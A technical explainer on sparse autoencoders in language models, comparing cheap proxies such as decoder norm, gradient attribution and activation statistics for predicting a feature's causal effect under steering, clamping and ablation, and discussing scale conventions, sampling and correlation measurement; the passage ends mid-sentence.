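# Cheap Proxies for the Causal Effect of Sparse Autoencoder Features

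## What does it mean to predict a feature's effect without intervening?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few components called features. Many features respond to something a person can name. For example, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

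A feature's effect on a model's output may not match the inputs that activate it. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature of Google's Gemma-2-2B that is active on the names of months. Strengthening it made the model write the digits of years. The feature turned out to respond only to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year is a likely continuation. In this hand-picked example, the effect makes sense in hindsight but would have been hard to predict from the label "months".

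The direct way to learn what a feature does is to change it inside the running model and compare the output with that of the unchanged model. This is easy for one feature, but doing it for a whole dictionary takes a lot of compute. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore look for proxies, which are quantities that take less compute than the experiment and might predict its result.

### From activations to features

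A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one long vector of numbers for each token. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A vector added to the stream at a middle layer can therefore affect the output both directly and by changing what later layers compute.

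Let h be the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token. An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

where W_enc is a matrix, b_enc a vector of constants, and σ a function that sets negative values (in some designs also small positive ones) to zero. The vector z has one entry per feature, and the entry z_i is the activation of feature i on that token. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

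ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Column i of W_dec is the decoder vector d_i, so the rebuilt vector ĥ is a constant plus z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + ..., with most terms zero. Training minimises the difference between ĥ and h, plus a penalty on activations that keeps the number of active features small. The lengths of the decoder vectors depend partly on convention, since doubling d_i and halving z_i leaves ĥ unchanged.

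Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remainder matters for experiments. If a researcher replaces h by the rebuilt vector and then edits a feature, the output changes partly because of the edit and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the form of edit that avoids the mixture:

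h′ = h + W_dec (z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited list of activations. Everything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place.

### Steering, clamping and ablation

Three common interventions are special cases of this formula. Steering adds a chosen coefficient c to the activation, which adds c·d_i to the stream. Clamping sets the activation to a chosen value v, which adds (v − z_i)·d_i. Ablation sets the activation to zero, which subtracts z_i·d_i. The displacement is the length of the vector added or subtracted. For steering, it equals the absolute value of c times the length of the decoder vector d_i.

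Steering, clamping and ablation can have different effects on the same feature. Suppose a feature has activation 8 in one context and 0 in another. Steering with coefficient 5 shifts both contexts in the same direction by the same amount. Clamping to 5 lowers the activation by 3 in the first context and raises it by 5 in the second. Ablation lowers it by 8 in the first and does nothing in the second. Duan (2026) chose additive steering in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* to avoid the sign change that clamping causes.

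Coefficients are also hard to compare across studies, because interpreting one requires knowing the length of the decoder vector and the scale of the surrounding activations. Duan uses a coefficient of 1. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scale theirs by the largest feature activation recorded on the prompt. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses unit-length directions and coefficients from −2000 to +1000. Its activations are also large, with an average length of 1577 on the prompt and about 840 on the generated text. A coefficient of 1000 is therefore about 63% of the average activation length on the prompt and about 119% on the generated text.

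### What must be fixed before an effect has a size

The effect of feature i is defined only after the experimenter has chosen the intervention and its strength, the tokens at which it acts, the contexts, and the measure of the output.

Whether a feature seems to have an effect can depend on the steering strength alone. Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with a feature that responds to the word "primary". At low and medium strength, they saw no effect on the continuation of "She saw a". At high strength, the model produced "school" over and over, as though the preceding word had been "primary".

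The sign of the push also matters. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features against known ground truth, describes a bug in its first steering code, which always pushed a feature in the positive direction. In one test model the matching feature pointed the opposite way, so the push drove the output into a region that a later function cuts off at zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. Correcting the sign removed the false zero.

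Duan edits only the last token of each context, while Chalnev and colleagues add their vector at every position when they evaluate steering. This choice is especially important for ablation, because ablating a feature on the last token changes nothing if the feature is inactive there, even if it contributed earlier in the sentence. A feature's effect also depends on the context, because the rest of the residual stream differs from one context to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same steering had different effects on different inputs and sometimes moved the output against the intended direction.

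That leaves the output measure. Four are in common use.

- **Change in one logit.** The experimenter picks a token and subtracts its logit before the edit from its logit after. A close relative is the change in the log-probability of a correct answer. Both suit cases with a known target, and neither registers what happens to unrelated tokens.
- **Length of the logit change.** Subtract the whole list of old logits from the new one, square the differences, sum them and take the square root. This needs no target.
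- **KL divergence.** If p(t) is the probability of token t before the edit and q(t) its probability after, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(t)·log(p(t)/q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions are identical.
- **Change in a behaviour rate.** The model writes full answers with and without the edit, and a classifier counts how many show some behaviour, such as refusing a request.

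An edit can change the logits a lot while causing little or no KL divergence. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 0.1 to every logit in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a logit change of length 22 and a KL divergence of zero. A similar effect may explain the group averages that Duan reports. For Pythia-70M, a small research model, the length of the logit change was roughly 33 to 38 and the KL divergence about 0.007. For Gemma-2-2B, the length was around 34, but the divergence was only 0.001. The length also tends to grow with the size of the vocabulary, because it sums over every token.

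A behaviour rate is closer to what users of a model care about, but it has its own distortions. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, counts refusals on 100 prompts with a keyword classifier that catches only 57.5% of refusals. It also scores each feature by the smallest coefficient that raises refusals by 10 percentage points, so a lower score means a stronger feature. Logits can shift a lot before any answer changes from compliance to refusal, so a feature may clearly affect the logits without changing the refusal rate.

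### Why the experiment is expensive

Khan and colleagues tested nine steering coefficients from 0 to 20 on each of their 100 prompts. Running this grid on all 16,384 features of one of their SAEs would take 16,384 × 9 × 100 = 14,745,600 completions, or about 13.1 million if features shared the unsteered runs. They instead selected between 75 and 300 features in each experimental condition. Testing 100 features required 90,000 completions.

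A full sweep is possible on a small model. Chalnev and colleagues measured the effect of every feature in a dictionary of the same size, using 896 texts of 32 tokens each. If that count is per feature, as their description suggests, the total is also about 14.7 million texts, though the texts are short and don't cover a grid of coefficients. The total grows with the dictionary, so the same grid on the 34-million-feature dictionary of Templeton and colleagues would need some 30 billion completions from a much larger model. About 65% of those features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, but even without them the count would exceed 10 billion.

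The table ranks proxies roughly by how much compute they need for a dictionary of 16,384 features and 100 prompts.

| Source of the prediction | Examples | Model runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Decoder norm, closeness to other decoder vectors, tokens the decoder vector points to | None |
| Activations on a corpus | How often and how strongly a feature is active, which features are active together | One forward pass per text, shared by all features |
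| Gradient | First-order prediction of a stated edit | 100 forward and 100 backward passes, shared by all features |
| One steered pass per feature | Shift in the next-token probabilities on a neutral prompt | About 16,384 forward passes |
| Full sweep | Measured effect at nine coefficients | About 14.7 million completions |

Steering takes much more compute than a gradient because the number of runs grows with the number of features. A single backward pass computes how a chosen output, such as the log-probability of one answer, responds to a small change in h in any direction. Multiplying that gradient by the edit (c·d_i for steering) predicts the edit's effect, and repeating the multiplication for 16,384 decoder vectors takes almost no compute. Researchers call the result attribution. It is exact only for very small edits, and each output measure needs its own backward pass. A count of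 refusals in generated text has no such gradient, at least not directly, because token sampling and the classifier's verdict are both discrete steps.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that ranks features by how their activations relate to the answer ranked one feature first and another 23rd. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the displacement was a quarter as long. Per unit of displacement, the model responded far more along the 23rd feature's direction than along the top feature's. We can call this responsiveness directional sensitivity. The gradient predicted both effects closely. Guo and colleagues selected this example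 after seeing their overall results, so it shows that such cases can occur but not how often they do.

A single steered forward pass is itself an intervention. It is a proxy only in the sense that its result is used to predict the outcome of a larger experiment. Arad and colleagues feed the model the words "In my experience," and strengthen one feature by a large factor. They check whether the tokens its decoder vector points to have become more likely, and use the result to predict how well the feature will steer longer texts.

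### Ranking, sizing and explaining

How good a proxy must be depends on its use, and ranking demands the least. Someone looking for strong features needs the proxy only to place them near the top of a list, and can then run the real experiment on that shortlist. Cutting 16,384 features to 300 reduces the hypothetical sweep from 14.7 million completions to 270,000. Most studies therefore report a rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiment will expose a weak feature that was shortlisted by mistake, but it will miss a strong feature that the proxy ranked 9,000th.

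Predicting the size of an effect requires more than ranking features correctly. Suppose three features have true effects of 1, 2 and 100, and a proxy predicts 1, 2 and 3. The ranking is perfect, but the third prediction is too low by a factor of more than thirty. Someone choosing a coefficient in advance needs to know the effect's size in the units of the output, so that the coefficient is strong enough to work but weak enough to leave the text readable.

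The third job is to support a causal claim, such as the claim that a certain feature makes the model refuse. A correlation between proxy and effect across a sample of features can't establish this, because the feature in question may be an exception. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* argues that activation evidence can't establish it either, and that one has to intervene and measure the change. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* makes the same point about geometry. Even a decoder vector that points in exactly the right direction may belong to a feature that the encoder never activates when the concept is present. A gradient is somewhat better evidence than activations or geometry because it comes from the model's own response to a specified edit, but for an edit of realistic size it is still an approximation that has to be checked.

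Interventions don't settle every causal question either, so even a proxy that predicted their results perfectly would share their limits. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a targeted intervention with the predicted result as moderate evidence about a feature's role in the model's own computation, and ask for tests of alternative pathways before they call the evidence stronger. They describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an edit changed the model's answer by sending a signal through a route that the unedited model doesn't use. An intervention can also miss a feature's role, because a model may rely on the feature and still give the same answer without it if a second pathway takes over.

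## Why would decoder norm predict effect size?

Decoder norm, the length of a feature's decoder vector, is one of the proxies that need no model runs. It could predict effect size because, with a fixed coefficient, a longer decoder vector changes the residual stream more, and a larger change to the stream usually changes the output more. Whether longer vectors do change the stream more depends on how the experimenter sets the coefficient and how training affects the lengths of the SAE's decoder vectors. How much the output then changes depends on how strongly the model responds to the vector's direction.

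### The first-order account

Take one feature with decoder vector d, and let ℓ(h) be the list of logits that the model produces when the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer and token is h. If the coefficient c is small, the logits change almost in a straight line:

ℓ(h + c·d) − ℓ(h) ≈ c·J·d

J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row per vocabulary token and one column per coordinate of h. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes as one coordinate changes. Now write d as its length ‖d‖ times a vector u that has length 1 and points the same way. Taking the length of both sides gives

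length of the logit change ≈ |c| × ‖d‖ × ‖J·u‖

The length of the logit change is roughly the coefficient times the decoder norm times the directional sensitivity, where the product of the first two is the size of the displacement. With a coefficient of 0.5, a norm of 2 and a sensitivity of 3, the length is about 3. A second feature with the same coefficient and sensitivity but a norm of 4 would change the logits by about 6. The slopes in J differ from one context to the next, so the sensitivity has to be averaged over contexts, while the norm stays the same.

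The same expansion applies to ablation, with the feature's activation replacing the coefficient. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, write the first-order effect of ablating a feature as −z·J·d, with an error that grows as the square of the activation z. Duan uses the steering version to explain his choice of proxies, but describes the approximation as only motivational. Neither paper derives how small a step must be for the approximation to hold in a real model.

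One of Duan's robustness checks is consistent with a linear response. If the logit change in every context were exactly c·J·d, raising the coefficient c would lengthen each change without altering its direction, so the cosine similarity between the change in one context and the average change over all contexts would stay the same. For a group of 32 GPT-2-small features, Duan reports an average absolute similarity of 0.6029 at a coefficient of 0.5, 0.6031 at 1 and 0.6036 at 2. But cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so the check doesn't show whether the effect doubled each time the coefficient did.

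### What the norm leaves out

Decoder norm contains no information about J, so it can't identify cases like the "Turkish" example from Guo and colleagues, where the smaller displacement had the larger effect. Geometry in the residual stream isn't a reliable guide to sensitivity either. Suvorikova and colleagues point out that two orthogonal decoder vectors can produce exactly the same logit change, because J can map both to the same vector.

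Duan's results for Pythia-70M show that sensitivity varies between features. All 300 decoder vectors he sampled have the same length, and his coefficient is always 1, so every feature gets a displacement of the same size. But the average length of the logit change was 37.6 in one group of 30 features and 32.9 in another. To first order, only directional sensitivity can explain this gap. Duan picked the two groups to compare side effects and tried to match them on predicted effect size, so the spread across the full sample is probably wider.

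As a group, features seem to lie along directions the model is fairly sensitive to. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey either removed or doubled a feature's activation in a four-layer transformer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. He compared this with the damage from other perturbations of the same size. Changing the features generally did more damage. However, this experiment compared features with other directions, and ranking features by norm depends on how much their sensitivities differ from one another.

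*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* makes a similar comparison at much larger displacements. On Qwen3-1.7B, steering three features together with a coefficient of −500 produced a combined displacement of about 955, while the control used random directions with a displacement of 1000. Both made the residual-stream vectors about 1.5 times as long. A detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions under joint steering and in 6 of 2,400 under the random directions. The joint-steering sample is small, but the difference is far too large for displacement to explain.

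Decoder norm is therefore a good proxy only if norms vary a lot compared with sensitivities. Taking logarithms turns the product of the three factors into a sum, which makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose the coefficient is fixed and norm and sensitivity are unrelated. If log-norm has standard deviation a and log-sensitivity has standard deviation b, the correlation between log-norm and log-effect is

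a / √(a² + b²)

If norm and sensitivity have equal spreads, the correlation between norm and effect size is 0.71. It drops to 0.45 if sensitivity has twice the spread of norm, and rises to 0.89 if sensitivity has half the spread. If long vectors tended to lie along insensitive directions, these correlations would be lower, and the sign could even reverse.

### KL divergence grows with the square

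The formula above is for the length of the logit change. KL divergence behaves differently for small steps. Let δ(t) be the change in the logit of token t. Softmax turns the old probabilities p(t) into new ones that are proportional to p(t)·exp(δ(t)), and putting these into the definition of the divergence gives an exact expression:

KL = log[ Σ p(t)·exp(δ(t)) ] − Σ p(t)·δ(t)

For small changes, exp(δ) is about 1 + δ + δ²/2, and log(1 + x) is about x − x²/2. After substitution, the terms in δ cancel and the leading term is

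KL ≈ ½ × [ Σ p(t)·δ(t)² − (Σ p(t)·δ(t))² ]

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Since each δ(t) is proportional to the displacement, the variance is proportional to the square of the displacement. Doubling the decoder norm at a fixed coefficient doubles the logit changes and quadruples the KL divergence.

The rule stops working for large logit changes, even in a model with only two tokens, each with probability 0.5. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.00499. Changes of 0.2 give 0.0199, almost exactly four times as much. But going from changes of 2 to changes of 4 raises the divergence only from 1.33 to 3.31, a factor of 2.5. The logits respond linearly throughout this example. The rule fails because changes of 2 already give one token 98% of the probability, which leaves less room for the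 distribution to change.

The logit changes in Duan's experiments appear to be small. The average divergences he reports correspond to a probability-weighted standard deviation in those changes of about 0.12 for Pythia-70M and about 0.04 for Gemma-2-2B.

Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so if all features had the same sensitivity, decoder norm would rank them equally well by logit change and by KL divergence. But the two measures involve different sensitivities. A feature that shifts thousands of very unlikely tokens scores high on the length of the logit change but low on KL divergence, which gives those tokens almost no weight. A correlation with decoder norm found using one measure may therefore not hold for the other.

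### The scale ambiguity

So far the argument has treated a feature's decoder norm as a fixed fact about it. In an SAE with a ReLU encoder, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, the norm is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Let w and b be the feature's encoder weights and bias, so that its activation is z = ReLU(w·h + b). Choose any positive number s, multiply w and b by s, and divide d by s. Then

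ReLU(s·w·h + s·b) = s·z, and (s·z)·(d/s) = z·d

The feature's contribution stays exactly the same for every input. The same rescaling works for a JumpReLU encoder, which also sets small positive values to zero, if its threshold is multiplied by s too.

Each feature can have its own s, so the decoder norms in a dictionary can be set to any positive values without changing the reconstructions. Any meaning a decoder norm has therefore comes from how the SAE was trained.

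### How training sets the norm

The simplest convention gives every decoder vector a length of 1. Some rule of this kind is necessary if the sparsity penalty is just the sum of the activations. Without it, training could keep halving all the activations and doubling all the decoder vectors, which would halve the penalty each time without reducing accuracy.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, trained with a penalty on the number of active features. Shrinking the activations doesn't change that number, so the penalty doesn't favor long decoder vectors over short ones. Training still rescales every decoder vector to length 1 after each update.

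Decoder norm can't rank the features in a dictionary like this, because they all have the same norm. Duan reports no variation in decoder norm among the 300 features sampled from each of three of the four dictionaries in his study, those for GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In the fourth, for Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was 26% of the mean, and features with longer decoder vectors tended to have larger effects.

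A second convention leaves the norms free and includes them in the penalty. Anthropic's 2024 update penalises the sum of z·‖d‖ over all features, which the team considered the most important improvement on its earlier method of fixing the norms at 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) keeps the product z·‖d‖ but passes it through a function that levels off for large values. Rescaling a feature by s leaves this product unchanged, so training can't lower the penalty by lengthening the decoder vectors and shrinking the activations to match. But this also means that neither the penalty nor the reconstruction error determines the norms.

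The final norms of such an SAE must then depend on where training starts and which path it takes. Anthropic's 2024 recipe starts all decoder vectors at the same length, between 0.05 and 1, and uses no weight decay, which would have favoured some choices of s over others. The norms may still carry some information. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the rescaling symmetry makes the squared lengths of a feature's encoder parameters and its decoder vector grow by equal amounts, so a feature that has to amplify its input a lot would end up with a long decoder vector. But Anthropic trains with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and doesn't preserve this balance.

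After training, Anthropic divides each decoder vector by its norm and multiplies the feature's encoder weights and bias by the same number. The SAE's predictions stay the same, but every decoder norm becomes 1 and the old norms remain only as scaling factors in the activations. Decoder norm might correlate strongly with effect size before this rescaling, but the correlation is undefined afterwards because every feature has the same norm.

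In a TopK SAE, rescaling a single feature can change the reconstruction if the selection uses raw activations. These SAEs keep the K largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, so changing the scale of one feature can change which features are kept. Suppose K is 1 and two features with decoder norm 1 have activations of 3 and 2 before the selection. The first is selected. Rescaling the second feature by s = 2 raises its activation to 4, so it is selected instead and the reconstruction changes.

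The Llama Scope dictionaries, from which Duan took his Llama features, rank features by activation times decoder norm, which removes the problem in the example. The first feature scores 3 × 1 = 3 and the rescaled one scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the first is selected again. With this rule, the norm of a TopK feature is as free to vary as that of a ReLU feature. Conventions can differ even within one study. Anthropic's researchers, in a comparison on the Transformer Circuits Thread, left decoder norms unconstrained for a gated SAE, which decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, but not for a TopK SAE.

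### Displacement under four interventions

Whether these conventions affect an experiment depends on how the experimenter sets the size of the push. Consider a feature with a decoder norm of 2, an activation of 4 in the current context and a maximum activation of 10 on some corpus. Rescaling it by s = 2 halves the norm to 1 and doubles the activation to 8 and the maximum to 20.

| Intervention | Displacement | Before rescaling | After rescaling | Role of decoder norm |
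|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the raw vector with coefficient 5 | 5 × norm | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 1 = 5 | Sets the size of the push |
| Steering the unit vector with coefficient 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | None |
| Clamping to twice the maximum activation | (2 × maximum − activation) × norm | (20 − 4) × 2 = 32 | (40 − 8) × 1 = 32 | Matters only together with activation |
| Ablation | activation × norm | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 | Matters only together with activation |

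Duan's experiments belong in the first row, where a correlation between norm and effect is partly a result of the units. Rescaling half of a ReLU dictionary's features by 10 and the other half by 0.1 changes neither the model nor the SAE's reconstructions. But if all the features are then steered with the same raw coefficient, their effects differ widely and correlate strongly with their norms. The norm would still be a useful predictor for someone who steers that dictionary with raw vectors, because the pushes differ in size, but the correlation wouldn't show that the model is more responsive to features with long vectors. One can test for that by dividing each effect by the norm or steering with unit vectors. As long as the response is linear, any remaining correlation has to come from directional sensitivity.

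*Steering grids* uses the second row. With unit vectors, norm can predict the effect only if it happens to be related to sensitivity.

In the last two rows, the effect depends on the product of activation and norm. Anthropic describes this product as conceptually the feature's activation when norms are unconstrained. Suvorikova and colleagues weight features by the average square of this product, computed with all norms set to 1. Norm alone may be a poor predictor of either intervention's effect, since a feature with a long decoder vector can have low activations. A proxy for ablation therefore also needs activation data, and in a dictionary of unit vectors, all differences in displacement come from the activations.

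Rescaling leaves the effect of clamping unchanged only if the clamp target is set as a multiple of an activation. Suppose the same feature is clamped to the fixed value 5 instead. Before rescaling, this amplifies the feature, raising its activation from 4 to 5 and adding a displacement of 2 along the decoder vector. After rescaling, the same clamp suppresses the feature, lowering its activation from 8 to 5 and producing a displacement of 3 in the opposite direction.

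### Comparing pushes across models

With unit vectors, a given steering coefficient produces the same size of displacement for every feature in a dictionary, but a displacement of 10 can still be negligible in one model and large in another. *Steering grids* measured the average length of the residual-stream vector at the steered layer over six prompts and chose its coefficients based on that average.

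| Model | Average length of the stream | Range of coefficients | Largest coefficient as a share of the length | A coefficient of 10 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1577 | ±1000 | 63% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | ±400 | 52% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | ±10 | 29% | 29% |

Relative size matters because transformers usually normalise the stream before each layer processes it. The Gemma 3 models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its coordinates. If the stream is 45 times as long, the same displacement changes the normalised vector by about a 45th as much. The Qwen and Llama layers differ in length by roughly this factor. Other things equal, directional sensitivity falls as the stream gets longer, so displacement divided by stream length is a better basis for comparing models or layers. Within one layer and one set of contexts, this division doesn't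 change the ranking of features by displacement.

An SAE's units can also differ from the model's. McDougall and colleagues note that activation lengths vary by orders of magnitude between layers and between parts of a layer. They divide the activations by a constant during training, then adjust the SAE's parameters so that it works on the original scale. Anthropic's recipe also rescales its training data, to an average length equal to the square root of the number of coordinates. If an SAE keeps its training scale, a steering vector must be converted to the model's scale before it is used. The conversion factor is the same for all features, so a mistake in it makes every coefficient wrong but doesn't change the features' relative displacements.

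Even the average length of the residual stream is only a rough guide to how much steering will change it. Adding a vector of length 1000 at right angles to a stream vector of average length, 1577, should lengthen it by a factor of about 1.18, but *Steering grids* measured a factor of 1.57 for one of its Qwen features. The paper attributes the difference to the shorter vectors of the generated tokens.

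Pushes of this size may be far outside the range where the first-order account holds, in which case a longer decoder vector need not have a larger effect. The unsteered Qwen model gave an AI disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Steering it with a feature that activates most strongly on such disclaimers did not produce more of them. The rate peaked near the unsteered model. At a coefficient of +500, a contemplative, philosophical voice had begun to replace the disclaimer, and at +1000 the rate was 0%. A peak like this could occur even if the logits responded linearly, because a phrase whose logits rise faster will eventually overtake the disclaimer. The number of disclaimers can therefore fall as the displacement along this direction grows.

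## How is the correlation measured across a large dictionary?

To calculate the correlation, researchers need the proxy's value and a measured effect for each feature. Because measuring effects takes a lot of compute, most studies use a sample of a few hundred features. The correlation depends on how the researchers drew the sample, where in the text they changed each feature, and how they combined many measurements into one effect size.

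### Which features to sample

Researchers first remove features that are almost never or almost always active. A dead feature has no activation to ablate and no activation statistics to use as a proxy. Features at the other extreme can have much larger effects than the rest. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) changed single features of Google's Gemma 3 models during multiple-choice tests and measured the effect on the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. At the last token of the prompt, random features with a median activation frequency of 0.13% moved the margin by 0.24 on average, while features with a median frequency of 58% moved it by 1.76. The frequent features were selected with an adapted error-detection method, HalluSAE, which tends to select features that push the answer logits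 directly, so frequency may not explain the whole gap.

Which rare features are excluded depends on how much text is sampled. Duan computes firing frequency from the last token of each of 2,048 contexts and drops features with a frequency near zero or near one. A feature active on one token in 10,000 has an 81% chance of never firing in that sample, but it would almost certainly fire in the 10 million tokens that Templeton and colleagues checked. Duan's results therefore apply to fairly common features. In three of his four samples, a typical feature is active on about 1% of contexts.

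A simple random sample of the remaining features may contain few frequent ones. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the features into frequency bands and drawing from each. Suppose a dictionary has 12,000 rare features, 3,000 intermediate ones and 1,000 frequent ones, and a researcher draws 100 from each band. Frequent features make up a third of this sample but a sixteenth of the dictionary, so to estimate the correlation for the whole dictionary, the researcher has to weight each sampled feature by the number of features it represents, which is 120 for a rare feature, 30 for an intermediate one and 10 for a frequent one.

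A proxy that merely tracks how frequent a feature is could appear to predict the effects of ablation, because frequency is related to displacement. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) found that ablation produced a median displacement of 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth.

Even a careful sample can miss the strongest features. In Noël's study, the feature with the largest effect directly raises the logit of the letter "k", and its effect was 12 times the second largest. Only about 20 of the 16,384 features in a dictionary act on the logits in this trivial way, so a random sample of 240 has roughly a 75% chance of containing none of them.

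### Which tokens to change

The researcher then fixes the intervention, its strength, the tokens and the contexts. Steering works whether or not a feature is active, so Duan can mix contexts where the feature is strongly active, contexts where it is weak or inactive, and random contexts. In three of his models, he uses 16 contexts of each kind. Ablation requires an active feature, and researchers commonly ablate it at the token where it is most active.

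The token on which a feature activates most strongly depends on the SAE as well as the language model. Noël compared six dictionaries that Google released for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, pairing features with similar decoder vectors. Paired features had their highest activation on the same token in only 30% to 48% of cases, depending on which two dictionaries were compared. Even when the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, the share was 60% for one pair of dictionaries and 52% for another.

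Noël trained six small dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights, changing one training choice at a time, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. The shared start was meant to make feature i comparable across all six. Noël then ablated 200 features in each dictionary, at up to six of the tokens where the feature was most active in that dictionary, and recorded the KL divergence. The variance of the effects broke down as follows.

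| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Feature | 16.9% |
| Dictionary | 3.2% |
| Particular combination of feature and dictionary | 12.5% |
| Token, within one feature and one dictionary | 67.4% |

Two thirds of the variance was among the top tokens of the same feature. The token's position in the text, the strength of the activation and its rank among the feature's top activations together explained only 0.5% of this variation, so a researcher can't correct for the choice of token with a simple formula.

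Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries about a feature's effect came from measuring at different tokens. An earlier draft of the study had concluded from this disagreement that causal importance isn't a property of a feature, but Noël withdrew the claim after measuring all six dictionaries at the same tokens. On a larger corpus, the share of variance due to particular combinations of feature and dictionary fell from 7.6% to about zero for Gemma-2-2B, and from 11.9% to 2.4% for Gemma-3-1B. With another rule for choosing the shared tokens, the share for Gemma-3-1B was 6.3%.

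These comparisons cover only 93 and 53 features, all active in all six dictionaries at shared tokens, and the study is a single-author preprint on two models from one family. More text didn't solve the problem, since a larger corpus contains more tokens that could be a feature's top token. When the corpus grew sixteenfold, the share of Gemma-2-2B features with the same top token in two of the trained dictionaries fell from 18% to 10%. Most tests of a proxy use one dictionary at a time, so this disagreement doesn't bias them directly, but it makes correlations from different dictionaries hard to compare unless the researchers match the tokens.

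A token's position in the text is only weakly related to the effect. In a separate analysis of 2,700 features, Noël found a correlation of −0.087 between position and effect, with slightly larger effects at earlier tokens. With so many features, this correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variance in ranks. Five of the dictionaries showed no significant relation.

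Special tokens need separate treatment. Many models place a marker at the start of every text, and SAEs often reconstruct its activation badly. In one of Google's dictionaries, the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction was 0.44 at the first position and about 0.93 elsewhere. Including that position changed the explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5, where a negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average activation. Noël warns that the handling of special tokens can reverse a comparison, though these figures measure reconstruction quality, not features' effects.

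### Averaging and noise

The next step is to average the measurements for each feature. KL divergence at a given token is repeatable, so the noise in the average comes mainly from which tokens the researcher happened to use. This noise weakens the correlation with any proxy:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √R, where R = B / (B + W/m)

B is the variance between features, W is the variance between tokens of the same feature, m is the number of tokens averaged, and R is the reliability of the effect estimates. The formula assumes that the tokens are drawn at random and that the noise is unrelated to the proxy.

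Noël's table gives rough values for B and W. Within one dictionary, the differences between features come from the first and third rows, so B is 16.9 + 12.5 = 29.4, and W is 67.4. Suppose a proxy has a true correlation of 0.6 with the average effect.

| Tokens averaged per feature | Reliability R | Correlation the study would find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

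A weak correlation from a study with one token per feature may therefore reflect poor effect estimates rather than a poor proxy. Adding features makes the estimate of the weakened correlation more precise, but only adding tokens per feature can bring it closer to 0.6.

### Spearman, Pearson and logarithms

Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data. It works badly on raw effect sizes because a few features can dominate the result. In samples of 300 features from nine dictionaries, Noël found that the largest effect was 33 to 464 times the median and the top 5% of features accounted for 36% to 73% of the total effect.

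Spearman correlation replaces each value by its rank and then computes Pearson correlation on the ranks, so an effect 464 times the median counts only as the largest in the sample. In one of Duan's results for Gemma-2-2B, a feature's average activation had a Spearman correlation of 0.925 with the number of later features that steering disturbed, but a Pearson correlation of only 0.318.

Taking logarithms before computing Pearson correlation also reduces the influence of extreme values and keeps information about size that ranks discard. If effect is proportional to decoder norm, a plot of log-effect against log-norm has a slope of 1. If effect is measured as KL divergence, the slope should be about 2 for small edits. Spearman correlation can't distinguish these cases. But an effect of zero has no logarithm, so the researcher must drop it or add a small constant, and the choice of constant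 can affect the result.

The choice of output measure also changes the correlation, even when the model runs are identical. Noël multiplied each decoder vector by the model's output matrix and used the spread of the resulting logit changes as a proxy. Across 1,500 features, this proxy had the following Spearman correlations with the effect of ablation:

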